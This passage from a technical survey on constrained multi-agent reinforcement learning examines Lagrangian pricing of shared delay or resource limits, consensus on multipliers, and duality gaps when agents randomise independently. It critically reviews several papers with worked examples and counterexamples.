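The approximation also assumes that devices use their whole cap. Fox and colleagues justify this by assuming that offloading benefits a device when no others offload. Offloading may not help when the server is crowded, and a device may then offload less than its cap allows. The other devices would overestimate congestion and offload too little. The outer loop should correct this over time. A device with unused room has a multiplier of zero, so the formula shows no gain from raising its cap, only harm to others, and the loop lowers the cap until the device uses all of it.

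Devices that are busy at the same times cause a more dangerous error. Suppose two devices each offload in half of all steps, with $\kappa(n)=n-1$. If their choices are independent, the other device is also offloading half the time when one offloads, so each incurs an average cost of 0.5 per offload. If both offload in the same steps, each incurs a cost of 1 every time. The caps and the average number of devices offloading are the same in both cases, so shared peaks in demand can make the approximation wrong even when the cost is linear.

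Devices that offload independently can also overload a server near saturation. For example, suppose a server can finish five tasks per step and serves ten devices that each offload in 30% of steps. When one device offloads, the expected total is 3.7 tasks, which is below capacity. But in about 10% of those cases, at least five other devices offload as well, and the server receives more than it can finish. Queueing delay rises steeply near capacity, so these few steps can account for most of the waiting. The error bound is little help here because it depends on $\kappa(N)$, the cost when all the devices offload together, which may be very large.

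Tasks that the server can't finish in one step carry over to the next, which the model leaves out. Fox and colleagues assume separable dynamics, in which a device's next state depends only on its own state and action. In their simulation, offloading always completes the batch within the step, however many devices offload, and congestion only raises the cost of that step. When many devices offload to a real server at once, they leave a backlog that slows later tasks, including those from devices that didn't offload at the time. The harm term in the gradient omits this later waiting, which biases the caps toward being too loose.

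An operator could replace $\kappa$ with the long-run mean delay of a queue at the total average load. This would account for waiting carried over between steps, but only if traffic is steady, which it was not when bursts coincided in the previous section.

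## Can agents share one price without a central controller?

When a delay budget is divided optimally, all agents that can still trade delay have the same multiplier. This suggests that an operator can charge every agent the same price for delay and let their responses determine the division, instead of dividing the budget first and waiting for the local multipliers to become equal.

Devices A and B from the previous section serve each task in 1 slot or 5, and their mean delays may sum to at most 4 slots. If each slot of delay costs $\lambda$, fast service is better for A once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, and for B once it exceeds 2. Below 0.5 both devices are slow and their delays sum to 10 slots. Between 0.5 and 2 only A is fast, and the sum is 6. Above 2 both are fast, and the sum is 2. The right price is therefore 2, where fast and slow service are equally good for B. If B then serves half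 its tasks fast, its mean delay is 3 slots and the total is exactly 4. The devices use 8 units of energy, the same as under the best pair of local limits, without needing a separate limit for each device.

### How one price splits the problem

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues apply this idea to systems with up to 1,000 agents. They assume separable dynamics, and each agent acts on its own state alone. They also assume that the system's reward and its constrained cost are sums of terms that each depend on one agent. Let $R_i$ be agent $i$'s average reward, $W_i$ its average cost, and $D$ the limit on the total cost of all $N$ agents. The Lagrangian is then

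$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i(\pi_i)-\lambda\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i(\pi_i)-D\Big)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[R_i(\pi_i)-\lambda\Big(W_i(\pi_i)-\frac{D}{N}\Big)\Big].$$

Each square bracket contains only one agent's policy. At a fixed price, each agent can therefore train alone on the reward $r_i-\lambda c_i$, and the resulting policies together form the best joint policy.

The term $D/N$ spreads the constant $\lambda D$ over the $N$ brackets so that they add up to the right total. No policy can change it, so it doesn't affect what any agent learns, and it doesn't limit any one agent's delay. For A and B, $D/N$ is 2 slots, but at the best price A's delay is 1 slot and B's is 3. Holding each device to 2 slots would raise their energy use from 8 units to 9.5.

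These assumptions suit devices that have their own queues and processors and share only a limit on their combined delay. For a limit $D$ on the mean delay over everybody's tasks, the backlog charge from the single-agent case gives the constraint

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(q_{i,t}-D\,n_{i,t}\big)\Big]\le 0,$$

where $q_{i,t}$ is device $i$'s backlog and $n_{i,t}$ the number of tasks it accepts. The total on the right is zero, so each agent's bookkeeping share is zero too. A shared server doesn't fit, since its dynamics aren't separable. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues themselves exclude traffic congestion, where one vehicle's actions change other vehicles' travel times.

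### Why the duality gap is zero

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues cite Paternain and colleagues' theorem for the zero duality gap, but that theorem concerns a single agent. A direct proof for many agents is short if there are finitely many states and actions and no agent can become trapped in part of its state space.

Let $K_i$ be the set of agent $i$'s possible occupation measures. As in the single-agent case, $K_i$ is convex, and it contains the measures of random as well as deterministic policies. Under separable dynamics, no equation links one agent's measure to another's, so the system can combine any choices from the $N$ sets. Its problem is

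$$\max_{\rho_1\in K_1,\dots,\rho_N\in K_N}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{s_i,a_i}\rho_i(s_i,a_i)\,r_i(s_i,a_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i}\sum_{s_i,a_i}\rho_i(s_i,a_i)\,c_i(s_i,a_i)\le D .$$

The single-agent argument also applies to all the agents together. If each agent averages its measures from the best solutions for two different limits, the average is still in $K_i$. Reward and cost are linear, so the best reward is again a concave function of $D$. If Slater's condition holds, a line that touches the graph of this function from above at $D$ has a finite slope. With that slope as the price, no combination of policies scores above the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero.

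The proof never mixes joint policies. Mixing them would be a problem because a mixture of two product policies is usually not a product policy. If two devices each offload half the time, their separate occupation measures are the same whether they take turns or flip independent coins. A cost that sums over devices is therefore the same in both cases.

For the same reason, a central controller that sees every state and picks every action can't do better in the long run. Agent $i$'s next state still depends only on its own state and action, so its long-run shares of time satisfy the equations that define $K_i$. Some local policy therefore gives it the same average reward and cost.

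The agents need to randomise. Without mixing, A and B need 12 units, as the previous section showed, while the dual value stays at 8. But with a single shared limit, some optimal solution has at most one agent mixing two deterministic policies, because an optimal corner of the linear program allows only one mixture. In the example, only B mixes. If the mixing agent always used whichever of its two policies has the lower cost, the system would still meet the limit. The loss would be at most the difference in reward between those two policies, however many agents there are.

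### Agreeing on the price

Finding the right price still seems to require a controller that adds up everybody's costs. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues replace it with consensus, a procedure in which agents reach a common value by repeatedly averaging with their neighbours in a communication network. Each agent $i$ keeps its own copy $\lambda_i$ of the price. Its policy takes $\lambda_i$ as an extra input, for reasons that a later section explains, and learns before deployment how to act at any price in a wide range. In operation, the policy stays fixed and the prices change:

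```
at every step, each agent i:
    acts on its own state and its own price λ_i
    observes its own cost c_i
    λ_i = max(0, λ_i + α (c_i − D/N))
    repeats ℓ times:
        λ_i = λ_i − ε (λ_i − average of the neighbours' prices)
```

Suppose device 2 can exchange messages with devices 1 and 3, but those two can't exchange messages directly. The three backlogs are allowed to total at most 6 tasks on average, so $D/N=2$. All prices start at 1, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$.

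| | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog in this step | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Price after the device's own update | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Price after averaging once | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Price after averaging twice | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.00 |

The total backlog is 8 tasks, 2 over the limit. Device 3 is below its share, so its own update lowers its price. Averaging then raises it again, and after enough rounds all three prices reach 1.05. Device 3's price for delay ends up higher than before because the system as a whole is over the limit, even though the device never receives the total.

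A central controller with the same step size would have raised the price to $1+0.1\times(8-6)/3$, or about 1.07. Consensus gives 1.05 because device 2 has two neighbours and so counts twice. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove in an appendix that their averaging weights each agent by its number of neighbours.

This weighting can make the system exceed its limit. The common price stops moving when the weighted average of the costs equals $D/N$. If devices 1 and 3 each have a mean backlog of 3 tasks and device 2 has 1, the weighted average is $(3+2\times1+3)/4=2$, so the price stays the same even though the total backlog is 7 and the limit is 6. The problem doesn't arise if all agents have the same number of neighbours, or if the two devices on a link always move their prices towards each other by equal amounts. If each device moves by a third of the difference on each link, the prices in the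 table become 1.20, 1.07 and 0.93 after one round, and their unweighted average stays at the central controller's value.

### How much disagreement costs

While the agents' costs differ, their own updates keep pulling the prices apart. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues bound the disagreement that remains in the long run by

$$\delta=\frac{\rho^{\ell}}{1-\rho^{\ell}}\,\alpha\,\sigma .$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the spread of the agents' costs, and $\rho$ is the largest share of the disagreement that can remain after one round of averaging. For the three devices, $\rho$ is 0.5. One round per step gives a bound of $\alpha\sigma$, and three rounds per step reduce it to $\alpha\sigma/7$.

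The bound is much weaker in large, sparse networks. In their experiments, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 and averaged once per step. With these settings, the bound is about $0.85\sigma$ for seven agents that can all communicate with one another. It is about $50{,}000\sigma$ for 1,000 agents in a ring, because information about a distant overload takes a very long time to arrive. More averaging rounds per step or a larger $\varepsilon$ would tighten the bound.

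Disagreement about the price matters only because it changes what agents do. Let $\Lambda$ be the most that any agent's long-run cost can change per unit of price, and $\epsilon$ the largest error in a learned policy's cost. If the average price converges to the best central price, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i\le D+\Lambda\sqrt N\,\delta+N\epsilon .$$

The condition on the average price is strong because weighting by neighbours can violate it, as in the example with a total backlog of 7.

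The bound also needs a finite $\Lambda$, which device A lacks because its delay jumps from 5 slots to 1 at a price of 0.5. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues acknowledge that exact policies chosen from a finite set jump like this, but argue that neural networks avoid the problem because their outputs vary smoothly with the price. However, smoothing only moves the error into the bound's $N\epsilon$ term. If the best delay jumps from 5 slots to 1, a policy whose delay changes continuously must be off by at least 2 slots at some price near the jump, and $N\epsilon$ includes this error once for every agent.

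### A simulated electricity grid

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues tested the method on simulated buildings with solar panels and batteries. At each step, a building's agent sees its current demand, its battery charge and the price of electricity. It chooses how much energy to take from the grid and how much from the battery, and may postpone the rest of its demand. The agents minimise their electricity bills while keeping their average total grid use below a cap, usually 27% of peak demand. The cap is on grid load, not delay. Each agent must also meet its own demand over the long run, and this constraint has a separate multiplier that the agent doesn't share.

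The researchers trained one policy for each of two building types, one with twice the demand of the other, and copied the policies to every building. Training took 27 minutes in all, and adding buildings required no more of it. In systems of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents, the agents' prices converged to a common value. Computing time grew in proportion to the number of agents. Fixed prices were hard to choose. Of 414 pairs of fixed prices for grid use and unmet demand, only seven kept grid use under the cap and stopped postponed demand from growing.

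To compare consensus with central control, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues gave seven agents with the same policies a single price, updated at every step from everybody's actual grid use. Over ten paired runs, costs were 0.086% higher with consensus than with this central price. Both versions always stayed under the cap of 47.14 kilowatt-hours, and grid use averaged 44.89 in each. The average price was 1.49 with consensus and 2.11 with the central controller. The extra weight on well-connected agents may explain part of this difference. The researchers conclude that the policies tolerate moderate errors in the price.

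The 0.086% measures the gap between the two versions, not the distance from the best possible policy. Both versions used about 5% less than the cap allowed while charging a positive price, which complementary slackness rules out at an exact optimum, so both probably gave up some savings. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say that they observed the near-equality on one test system and that their theory doesn't guarantee optimality. The slack also made the cap easier to keep. They estimated $\Lambda$ at 8.44 kilowatt-hours per unit of price, so for seven agents the spare 2.25 kilowatt-hours allow for a disagreement $\delta$ of only about 0.1.

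### Meeting the cap by never doing the work

When the researchers switched off the averaging and kept the same policies, total grid use stayed under the cap, but the prices never converged. The two buildings with double demand reached the maximum price of 15, and the system's postponed demand kept growing. Electricity also cost more than with consensus. At caps of 30% and 40% of peak demand, the agents again failed without consensus and succeeded with it. A cap of 20% was too low even with consensus.

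The update rule explains the failure. Without averaging, agent $i$'s price rises whenever its own cost exceeds $D/N$. This is exactly the dual update for a local limit of $D/N$, so a term that was only bookkeeping becomes a real limit. In a system of seven buildings where two have double demand, each of those two has two ninths of the demand but only one seventh of the cap. With consensus, they can use more than an equal share because the others use less. Without it, they can't detect the others' unused share, so their prices keep rising and they keep postponing demand.

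Postponed demand is a backlog, so this result is a warning for anyone who has to limit delay. By Little's law, if demand arrives at a steady rate and the backlog grows without limit, the mean delay does too. A monitor that checked only grid use would have reported success whether or not the agents used consensus.

The local rule on unmet demand wouldn't be enough to limit delay even if the agents had followed it. It requires the long-run average of new demand minus delivered energy to be zero. That difference is the change in the backlog at each step, so the rule only prevents the backlog from growing in proportion to time. A building that postpones 100 kilowatt-hours in its first week and never delivers them still satisfies the rule, because 100 divided by the length of the run goes to zero as the run gets longer. A delay limit must constrain the size of the backlog, as the constraint on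 $q_{i,t}-D\,n_{i,t}$ does. The theory of Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also doesn't guarantee that the multiplier for the local rule converges, which they leave to future work.

### When agents affect one another

If one agent's actions lengthen another's queue, each agent needs to know both the price and how its actions change the other agents' costs. Learning those effects requires more communication.

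*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) allows any such coupling. Its limits apply to the long-run average of all agents' costs. Each agent sees the full state and every agent's actions, but only its own rewards and costs. It sends its neighbours its multipliers and the weights of its critic. The agents average these critic weights to build a common estimate of how a joint action affects the whole system. The averaging must count every agent equally, so the bias in the three-device example can't occur.

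Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the agents' multipliers come to agree and converge to an equilibrium. They assume that for any given multipliers, learning leads to a single policy that changes continuously with the multipliers. The equilibrium doesn't always satisfy the constraints. The algorithm keeps the multipliers within a bounded range, and the proof that the constraints hold applies only if the final multipliers lie strictly inside that range.

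The published equilibrium condition treats the agents separately, so satisfying it would require each agent's own cost to equal the limit. That is impossible in the researchers' test, where five simulated firms chose how much to produce for a shared market under a constraint that depended on the market price. The limit was 0.75, and one firm's constraint cost was always zero. Averaging the agents' updates gives a more sensible condition. If the common multiplier settles strictly between zero and its maximum, the average cost must equal the limit. In the test, the firms' multipliers converged to a common value and violations stayed near zero.

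In a large network, no agent can observe all the others. In *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume that agents' influence on one another falls exponentially with the number of links between them. Each agent exchanges states, actions, estimated values and multipliers only with agents at most $\kappa$ links away, and the error from ignoring the rest also falls exponentially with $\kappa$. Every agent has its own limit and multiplier, so there is no common price, but an agent needs its neighbours' multipliers to judge how much its actions harm them. Ying and colleagues point out that separate limits are stricter than one limit on the average.

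Their theorem concerns discounted sums and guarantees an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policies or the multipliers bring almost no further progress. At an exact stationary point, an agent can break its limit only if its multiplier has reached the maximum that the algorithm allows, because otherwise raising the multiplier would still bring progress. The theorem doesn't rule out this case, so it doesn't guarantee that every agent stays within its limit. The policies may also be only locally optimal.

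*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to policies that also depend on neighbours' states and policy parameters. Agents still collect states, actions and rewards from several links away. To keep multipliers and policy parameters more private, each agent sends its true values only to direct neighbours, along with running estimates of everyone else's. This privacy is limited. Dai and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values, so every agent eventually learns every multiplier. Each message must also contain estimates for all agents, so its size grows with the number of agents.

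The main theorem of Dai and colleagues is weaker than the earlier one. It covers stationarity of the policies but not of the multipliers, and they state that the resulting policy need not be feasible. Their evidence that agents meet the limits comes from a simulation of 25 transmitters sharing 16 access points. A transmission failed if another reached the same point at the same time. Each transmitter had a budget that let it send in about 36% of steps, measured by a discounted sum. Packets expired after two steps, so the simulation limited delay by dropping packets. All three algorithms started over the transmission budget, and the new one was the first to meet it and delivered the most packets. But each agent received rewards from up to three links away, on a grid where no two agents are more than four links apart, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of ignoring distant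 agents.

In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents have separable dynamics but share rewards and costs in pairs, as when two robots collide. Before each action, the agents in each pair exchange messages. A message gives the best total the pair could achieve for each action the recipient might take, taking into account the messages the sender has received from its other partners. After several rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest total. This lets agents take turns at a shared resource, which they can't do by choosing at random independently. The messages find the best joint action exactly if the links between agents form no loops, and approximately otherwise. Each agent updates its own multiplier, but the method uses the average over all agents, which a central coordinator must compute. The researchers leave a version based on neighbours'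 messages to future work.

They prove that the average multiplier converges to its best value if Slater's condition holds. In their experiments, up to ten agents had to cover targets under a limit of zero collisions. No policy can stay strictly below that limit, so the condition fails, and the multiplier can rise during training but never fall. They also concede that their guarantees don't strictly apply to the policy the agents execute, because the method estimates collisions for a policy that ignores the price. Finally, the theorem relies on the single-agent result for a zero duality gap. The proof with separate occupation measures can't establish a zero gap here, because a collision depends on what two agents do at the same moment.

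## Does pricing the constraint still work when agents randomise independently?

Pricing the constraint leaves no duality gap when each agent's states and costs depend only on its own actions. When two devices can collide at a server, however, the cost depends on the pair of actions they take in the same step. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen and colleagues, proves that the gap can then be positive, in which case no price leads independent agents to their best policy within the limits.

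In the model, all agents maximise the same average reward. Each constraint requires a discounted sum of "safety scores" to reach a minimum value. These constraints don't concern delay, but a delay limit can be written in the same form by giving a step a higher score when tasks wait less.

### What independence does to the set of policies

The single-agent argument relied on a convex set of occupation measures. When two agents randomise independently, their joint measure must also satisfy

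$$\rho(s,a_1,a_2)\,\rho(s)=\rho_1(s,a_1)\,\rho_2(s,a_2)$$

for every state and every pair of actions. Here $\rho(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, and $\rho_i(s,a_i)$ is the share spent in $s$ with agent $i$ taking action $a_i$. Dividing both sides by $\rho(s)^2$ gives the usual rule for independent events, that the probability of a pair is the product of the two separate probabilities. With more agents, an equation of this kind links each agent to all the others together.

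The equation is quadratic because it multiplies unknowns by each other, and its solutions don't form a convex set. Suppose there is one state and two agents, each choosing 0 or 1. Always playing (0,0) satisfies the equation, and so does always playing (1,1). In the average of these two solutions, each pair occurs half the time. The share of (0,0) is then 1/2, but each agent plays 0 half the time, so independence would require a share of 1/4.

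Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for problems that have both the constraints and the quadratic equations, and they cite work suggesting that such problems are probably NP-complete. Removing the quadratic equations leaves a linear program. If the constraints are removed instead, standard methods find an optimal deterministic policy, which independent agents can carry out.

### A gap of 3/4 with two agents

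Their first example has two agents, one state and two actions. The agents earn a reward of 1 when their actions match. The first safety score is 1 when they play (0,0), and the second is 1 when they play (1,1). All other rewards and scores are zero. The discount factor is 1/2, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 2. The discounted sum of each safety score must be at least 1/8.

In one example, a sender and a receiver each pick one of two channels. A packet gets through only if they pick the same channel, and each channel serves a different user. The constraints guarantee each user a sixteenth of the slots, weighted by the discount. If a user got no slots, their queue would grow forever.

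Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second agents play 0. The problem is

$$\max_{p,q}\; 2pq+2(1-p)(1-q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 2pq\ge\tfrac18,\quad 2(1-p)(1-q)\ge\tfrac18 .$$

To solve it, let $x=\sqrt{pq}$ and $y=\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so $x\le(p+q)/2$ and $y\le1-(p+q)/2$, which gives $x+y\le1$. The constraints require $x$ and $y$ to be at least 1/4. The reward $2(x^2+y^2)$ is therefore highest when one of them is at its minimum of 1/4 and the other is at its maximum of 3/4, which gives $2(1/16+9/16)=5/4$. The agents reach this reward at $p=q=1/4$ or $p=q=3/4$, and their actions then differ in three eighths of all steps.

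For the dual value, put prices $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the two scores. At any prices, always playing (0,0) or always playing (1,1) is best, so the dual function is

$$d(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=2+2\max(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)-\tfrac18(\lambda_1+\lambda_2).$$

Raising either price from zero can only increase $d$, so $d$ reaches its minimum of 2 when both prices are zero. The duality gap is $2-5/4=3/4$. The constraints reduce the independent agents' reward by more than a third, even though zero prices normally mean that constraints don't reduce the reward at all.

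| Behaviour | Reward | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (0,0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always (1,1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Each agent flips its own fair coin | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each agent plays 0 with probability 1/4 | 5/4 | 1/8 | 9/8 |
| Both agents follow one shared fair coin | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) in the first step, (1,1) ever after | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Varying the threshold shows where the single-agent proof of a zero gap fails. If both scores must reach $z$, for $z$ up to 1/2, the best reward for independent agents is $2-2\sqrt{2z}+2z$. This falls from 2 at a threshold of zero to 5/4 at 1/8 and 1 at 1/2. A concave function with the same endpoints would be at least 1.75 at 1/8, the height of the straight line between them. The proof needs a line that touches the graph of best reward against threshold at the chosen threshold and never falls below the graph, and no such line exists here.

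### What a shared coin is worth

If both agents follow the same fair coin, they always match, earn a reward of 2 and give each score a total of 1. A biased coin also works, as long as each side has a probability of at least 1/16. The whole loss of 3/4 therefore arises because the agents cannot correlate their actions.

Chen and colleagues show that the gap has this meaning in general. At fixed prices no constraint remains, so some deterministic joint policy is optimal. Independent agents can carry it out, since it involves no randomness. The dual value is therefore the same for independent agents as for a central controller, and by the single-agent theorem it equals the best reward that the controller can earn within the limits. So

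$$\Delta=\text{best reward with correlated actions}-\text{best reward with independent actions}.$$

Control theorists had already studied the geometry behind this for teams whose members observe different things. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, found that the probability distributions such teams can produce generally form a non-convex set. They also proved that shared randomness doesn't help a team with a single expected cost and no constraints, if no member's action affects what another observes. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019) explains why. Shared randomness makes the set of policies convex, but the corners of that set are deterministic policies, and a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner. A constraint can exclude those corners, and the best remaining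 policy may then be a mixture that requires shared randomness.

Agents can share a coin without communicating during operation if an engineer gives them the same pseudorandom number generator and seed. They can also use a clock instead of a coin. In the example, playing (0,0) in the first step and (1,1) in every later step earns the full 2, because the first step has half of the total weight. For long-run averages, agents could run one policy for a long block of steps and then another, with block lengths proportional to the coin's probabilities. If no policy can trap the system, the effect of each switch becomes negligible as the blocks grow.

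The agents' clocks must agree, however. If the sender and receiver change channels at every slot and one of them runs a slot late, they never match. If they change only every 1,000 slots, the same error wastes one slot in a thousand, but users wait longer. A lightly loaded user whose channel is off half the time waits about 250 slots on average, even though its share of the slots is far above the minimum.

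Agents that all receive the same changing multipliers can use them to switch together without a separate signal. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains agents to cover several areas. Each agent acts on its own state and the current multipliers, which keep changing during operation. If the multipliers stayed fixed, an agent would visit only the area with the highest multiplier.

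### What the primal-dual method guarantees

In the two-agent example, this switching already happens during training. Suppose both prices start at zero and the agents begin with (0,0). The second score is 1/8 too low, so with a step size of $\eta$ its price rises to $\eta/8$, while the first price stays at zero. The agents switch to (1,1), which raises the first price to $\eta/8$ and returns the second to zero. They then go back to (0,0), and the cycle repeats. Chen and colleagues observed this switching in a simulation and proved that, with exact learning, every policy the method produces breaks a limit.

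The training sequence as a whole does much better. Half its policies play (0,0) and half play (1,1), so it has the same averages as a fair coin that both agents follow. Agents that replay the sequence on a shared clock earn 2 and satisfy both constraints, but if each agent picks a policy from the sequence independently, their actions match only half the time. Agents that keep separate copies of the prices, as in the consensus method, face a similar risk. The two prices never differ by more than $\eta/8$, so a small disagreement between the copies can make the agents choose different channels.

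The general guarantee applies to a method that keeps each multiplier between zero and a cap. Let $V_0$ be the reward and $V_k$ the $k$-th of $K$ scores, both as discounted sums, and let $\xi_k$ be the score's threshold. If some product policy exceeds every threshold by a margin $\zeta_k$, the caps are

$$\bar\lambda_k=\frac{2}{\zeta_k}\left(\frac1{1-\gamma}+\Delta\right).$$

After $T$ updates, the average reward of the policies is below that of the best product policy by at most a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. For the constraints, the proof supports the bound

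$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar\lambda_k\,\max\Big\{0,\ \xi_k-\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}V_k(\pi_t)\Big\}\le 2\Delta+O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt T}\right).$$

The $2\Delta$ term doesn't shrink with more training. The caps act as weights, so the shortfall on any one score is at most $2\Delta/\bar\lambda_k$ in the limit. In the example, the margin is 3/8 and the cap is 44/3, so the bound allows an average shortfall of about 0.10 against a threshold of 0.125. The guarantee is therefore weak, even though the actual average shortfall is zero.

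The published theorem is stronger because it counts each policy's shortfall before averaging, so a surplus at one update can't offset a shortfall at another. It fails in the example, where every policy misses one threshold by 1/8. The weighted shortfall is therefore $44/3\times1/8=11/6$ however long training lasts, which exceeds $2\Delta=3/2$. The proof fails because it first fixes a set of comparison prices for the whole run and then lets them change at every update.

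The $2\Delta$ term is unnecessary for the average and arises only because the proof compares the run with the best product policy. If the proof instead uses the best correlated policy, the same steps show that the average shortfall goes to zero and the average reward approaches the dual value. This guarantee covers only agents that replay the run together. The published algorithm returns a single policy drawn at random from the run, and in the example that policy always breaks a limit.

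Kahe and Kebriaei accept that the gap can be positive and evaluate it at the point where their distributed algorithm converges. They also account for neural networks that can't represent every policy, though the gap caused by independence would remain even if the networks were perfect. If agent $i$'s network can match any of that agent's policies to within a total error of $\epsilon_i$, the agents together can match any product policy to within $\sum_i\epsilon_i$, so ten agents with errors of 0.01 each could have a joint error of 0.1.

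### Training without prices

Chen and colleagues also propose a method that avoids the duality gap by not using prices. At each update, the agents check the safety scores in random order. If they find one below its threshold by more than a set tolerance, they adjust their policies to raise it. Otherwise they adjust them to raise the reward. To adjust its policy, an agent multiplies the probability of each of its actions by $e^{\alpha Q}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $Q$ is the total reward or safety score the agent expects after that action if the others follow their current policies.

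This method has an error of its own. An action's advantage is how much more it yields than the current policy does on average. Each agent estimates the advantage of its own actions, but what matters is the advantage of the joint action. Let $\chi_k$ be the largest possible difference between the joint advantage and the sum of the agents' separate advantages, where $k=0$ refers to the reward. With $N$ agents, the shortfall in reward is at most of order

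$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{T(1-\gamma)^5}}+\frac{\chi_0}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

and the constraint violation has the same form with the largest $\chi_k$ among the safety scores. The second term disappears when the value of a joint action is a sum of separate terms for each agent. This happens in the separable systems of the previous section if each agent acts only on its own state. It generally doesn't happen with congestion, where the harm one device does depends on how many others offload.

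In the two-agent example, $\chi_1$ is 1. If both agents always play 1, neither can raise the first score by switching alone, but switching together raises it by 1 in that step. Since $(1-\gamma)^2=1/4$, the error term is 4, twice the highest total any score can reach. The theorem's tolerance is at least 8, so the agents would never correct a violation.

A separate theorem shows that the method can still succeed in this example if the agents aim for scores slightly above the thresholds and start fairly close to the solution, with $p$ and $q$ within a factor of 1.5 of each other and $pq$ between 0.06 and 0.135. With a step size of 0.001, the theorem guarantees that after about 51,000 updates the agents meet both limits and $p$ and $q$ are within 0.014 of 1/4. In simulations from five such starting points, the agents met the limits after 2,500 updates. They reached the best reward for independent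 agents, 5/4, which is well below the 2 available with a shared coin.

The outcome depends heavily on the starting point. If both agents start by playing 0 and 1 with equal probability, a common default, either action matches the other agent's action half the time. Neither agent has a reason to change, both limits hold, and the reward stays at 1.

Chen and colleagues' second example reverses the ranking. The agents now earn a reward only for (0,0), while a single safety score counts both (0,0) and (1,1) and must total at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. Always playing (0,0) maximises the reward and satisfies the constraint. The primal-dual method starts with a Lagrange multiplier of zero, so its first update maximises the reward alone and finds this policy.

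The method without prices never meets the limit if it starts with $p+q=1$. Suppose the first agent mostly plays 0 and the second mostly plays 1. To match more often, each moves towards the other's usual action by an equal amount, so $p+q$ stays at 1. The score can't exceed 1 on this line, and the agents again get stuck at $p=q=1/2$. If they start with $p+q$ below 1 and take small steps, they meet the limit but settle near (1,1), where the reward is only about 0.006. To get from there to (0,0), they would have to pass through policies that break the limit.

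### Theorems that reach the opposite conclusion

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, state that the duality gap is zero for a broad class of cooperative problems. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), agents receive observations that may reveal only part of the state. Each agent's policy can depend on the time and on everything the agent has observed and done. The costs are discounted sums, and the theorem explicitly excludes common randomness.

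The apparent conflict arises partly because the papers consider different policy classes. Chen and colleagues consider policies that depend only on the current state. Their first example has only one state, so each agent must use the same probabilities at every step. Khan and Subramanian also allow policies that depend on time, such as playing (0,0) once and (1,1) from then on, which earns 2 and closes the gap.

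Timing and memory no longer help if the example is changed so that only the first step counts and all later rewards and scores are zero. In that step, each of the two matching pairs must have a probability of at least 1/16. The best reward for independent agents is then 5/8 and the dual value is 1, so the gap is 3/8. This problem satisfies every assumption of the theorem, so the theorem is false as stated. Slater's condition holds because two independent fair coins give each matching pair a probability of 1/4, above the required 1/16.

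The mistake is in the convexity argument. The proof lets each agent draw a whole policy at the start from its own private distribution, then applies a minimax theorem that requires the set of resulting joint distributions to be convex. But averaging two of these joint distributions can correlate the agents' draws. Suppose both agents always draw "play 0" under one distribution and "play 1" under the other. Under an equal average of the two, the agents both play 0 or both play 1, each with probability one half. This requires a shared coin, so the average is outside the set. Averaging each agent's distribution separately would keep the draws independent, but the Lagrangian would no longer be convex, which the theorem also requires.

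Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, repeat the theorem and the argument and build a learning method on them. An imaginary coordinator sees only what all agents know and sends each agent a rule for turning its private history into action probabilities. To keep the agents' choices independent, Khan and Subramanian forbid the coordinator from randomising between rules. They also note that solving the Lagrangian problem with the optimal multipliers may yield a policy that violates the constraints. An optimal policy may then need to randomise between equally good rules, which their restriction forbids, and they note that it is hard to say how it should do so.

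The theorem does hold if the agents can share randomness. The set of all joint distributions over their policies is convex, and the Lagrangian is linear in those distributions, so the rest of the proof works. In *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, Khan and Subramanian (2025) state that zero duality gaps in teams generally require joint randomisation, so their later position agrees with the result of Chen and colleagues.

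The 2025 work also compares different kinds of randomness. If each agent privately draws a policy at the start, the team can achieve nothing that it couldn't achieve with independent randomness at each step. If the agents draw their policies jointly, it makes no difference whether those policies are deterministic or random. With finitely many possible observations, a joint draw at the start is also equivalent to a coordinator that randomises between rules at every step. These equivalences hold for expected discounted costs, but within a single run, a draw at the start and a new draw at every step can still differ, as they can with a single agent.

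### Many similar agents

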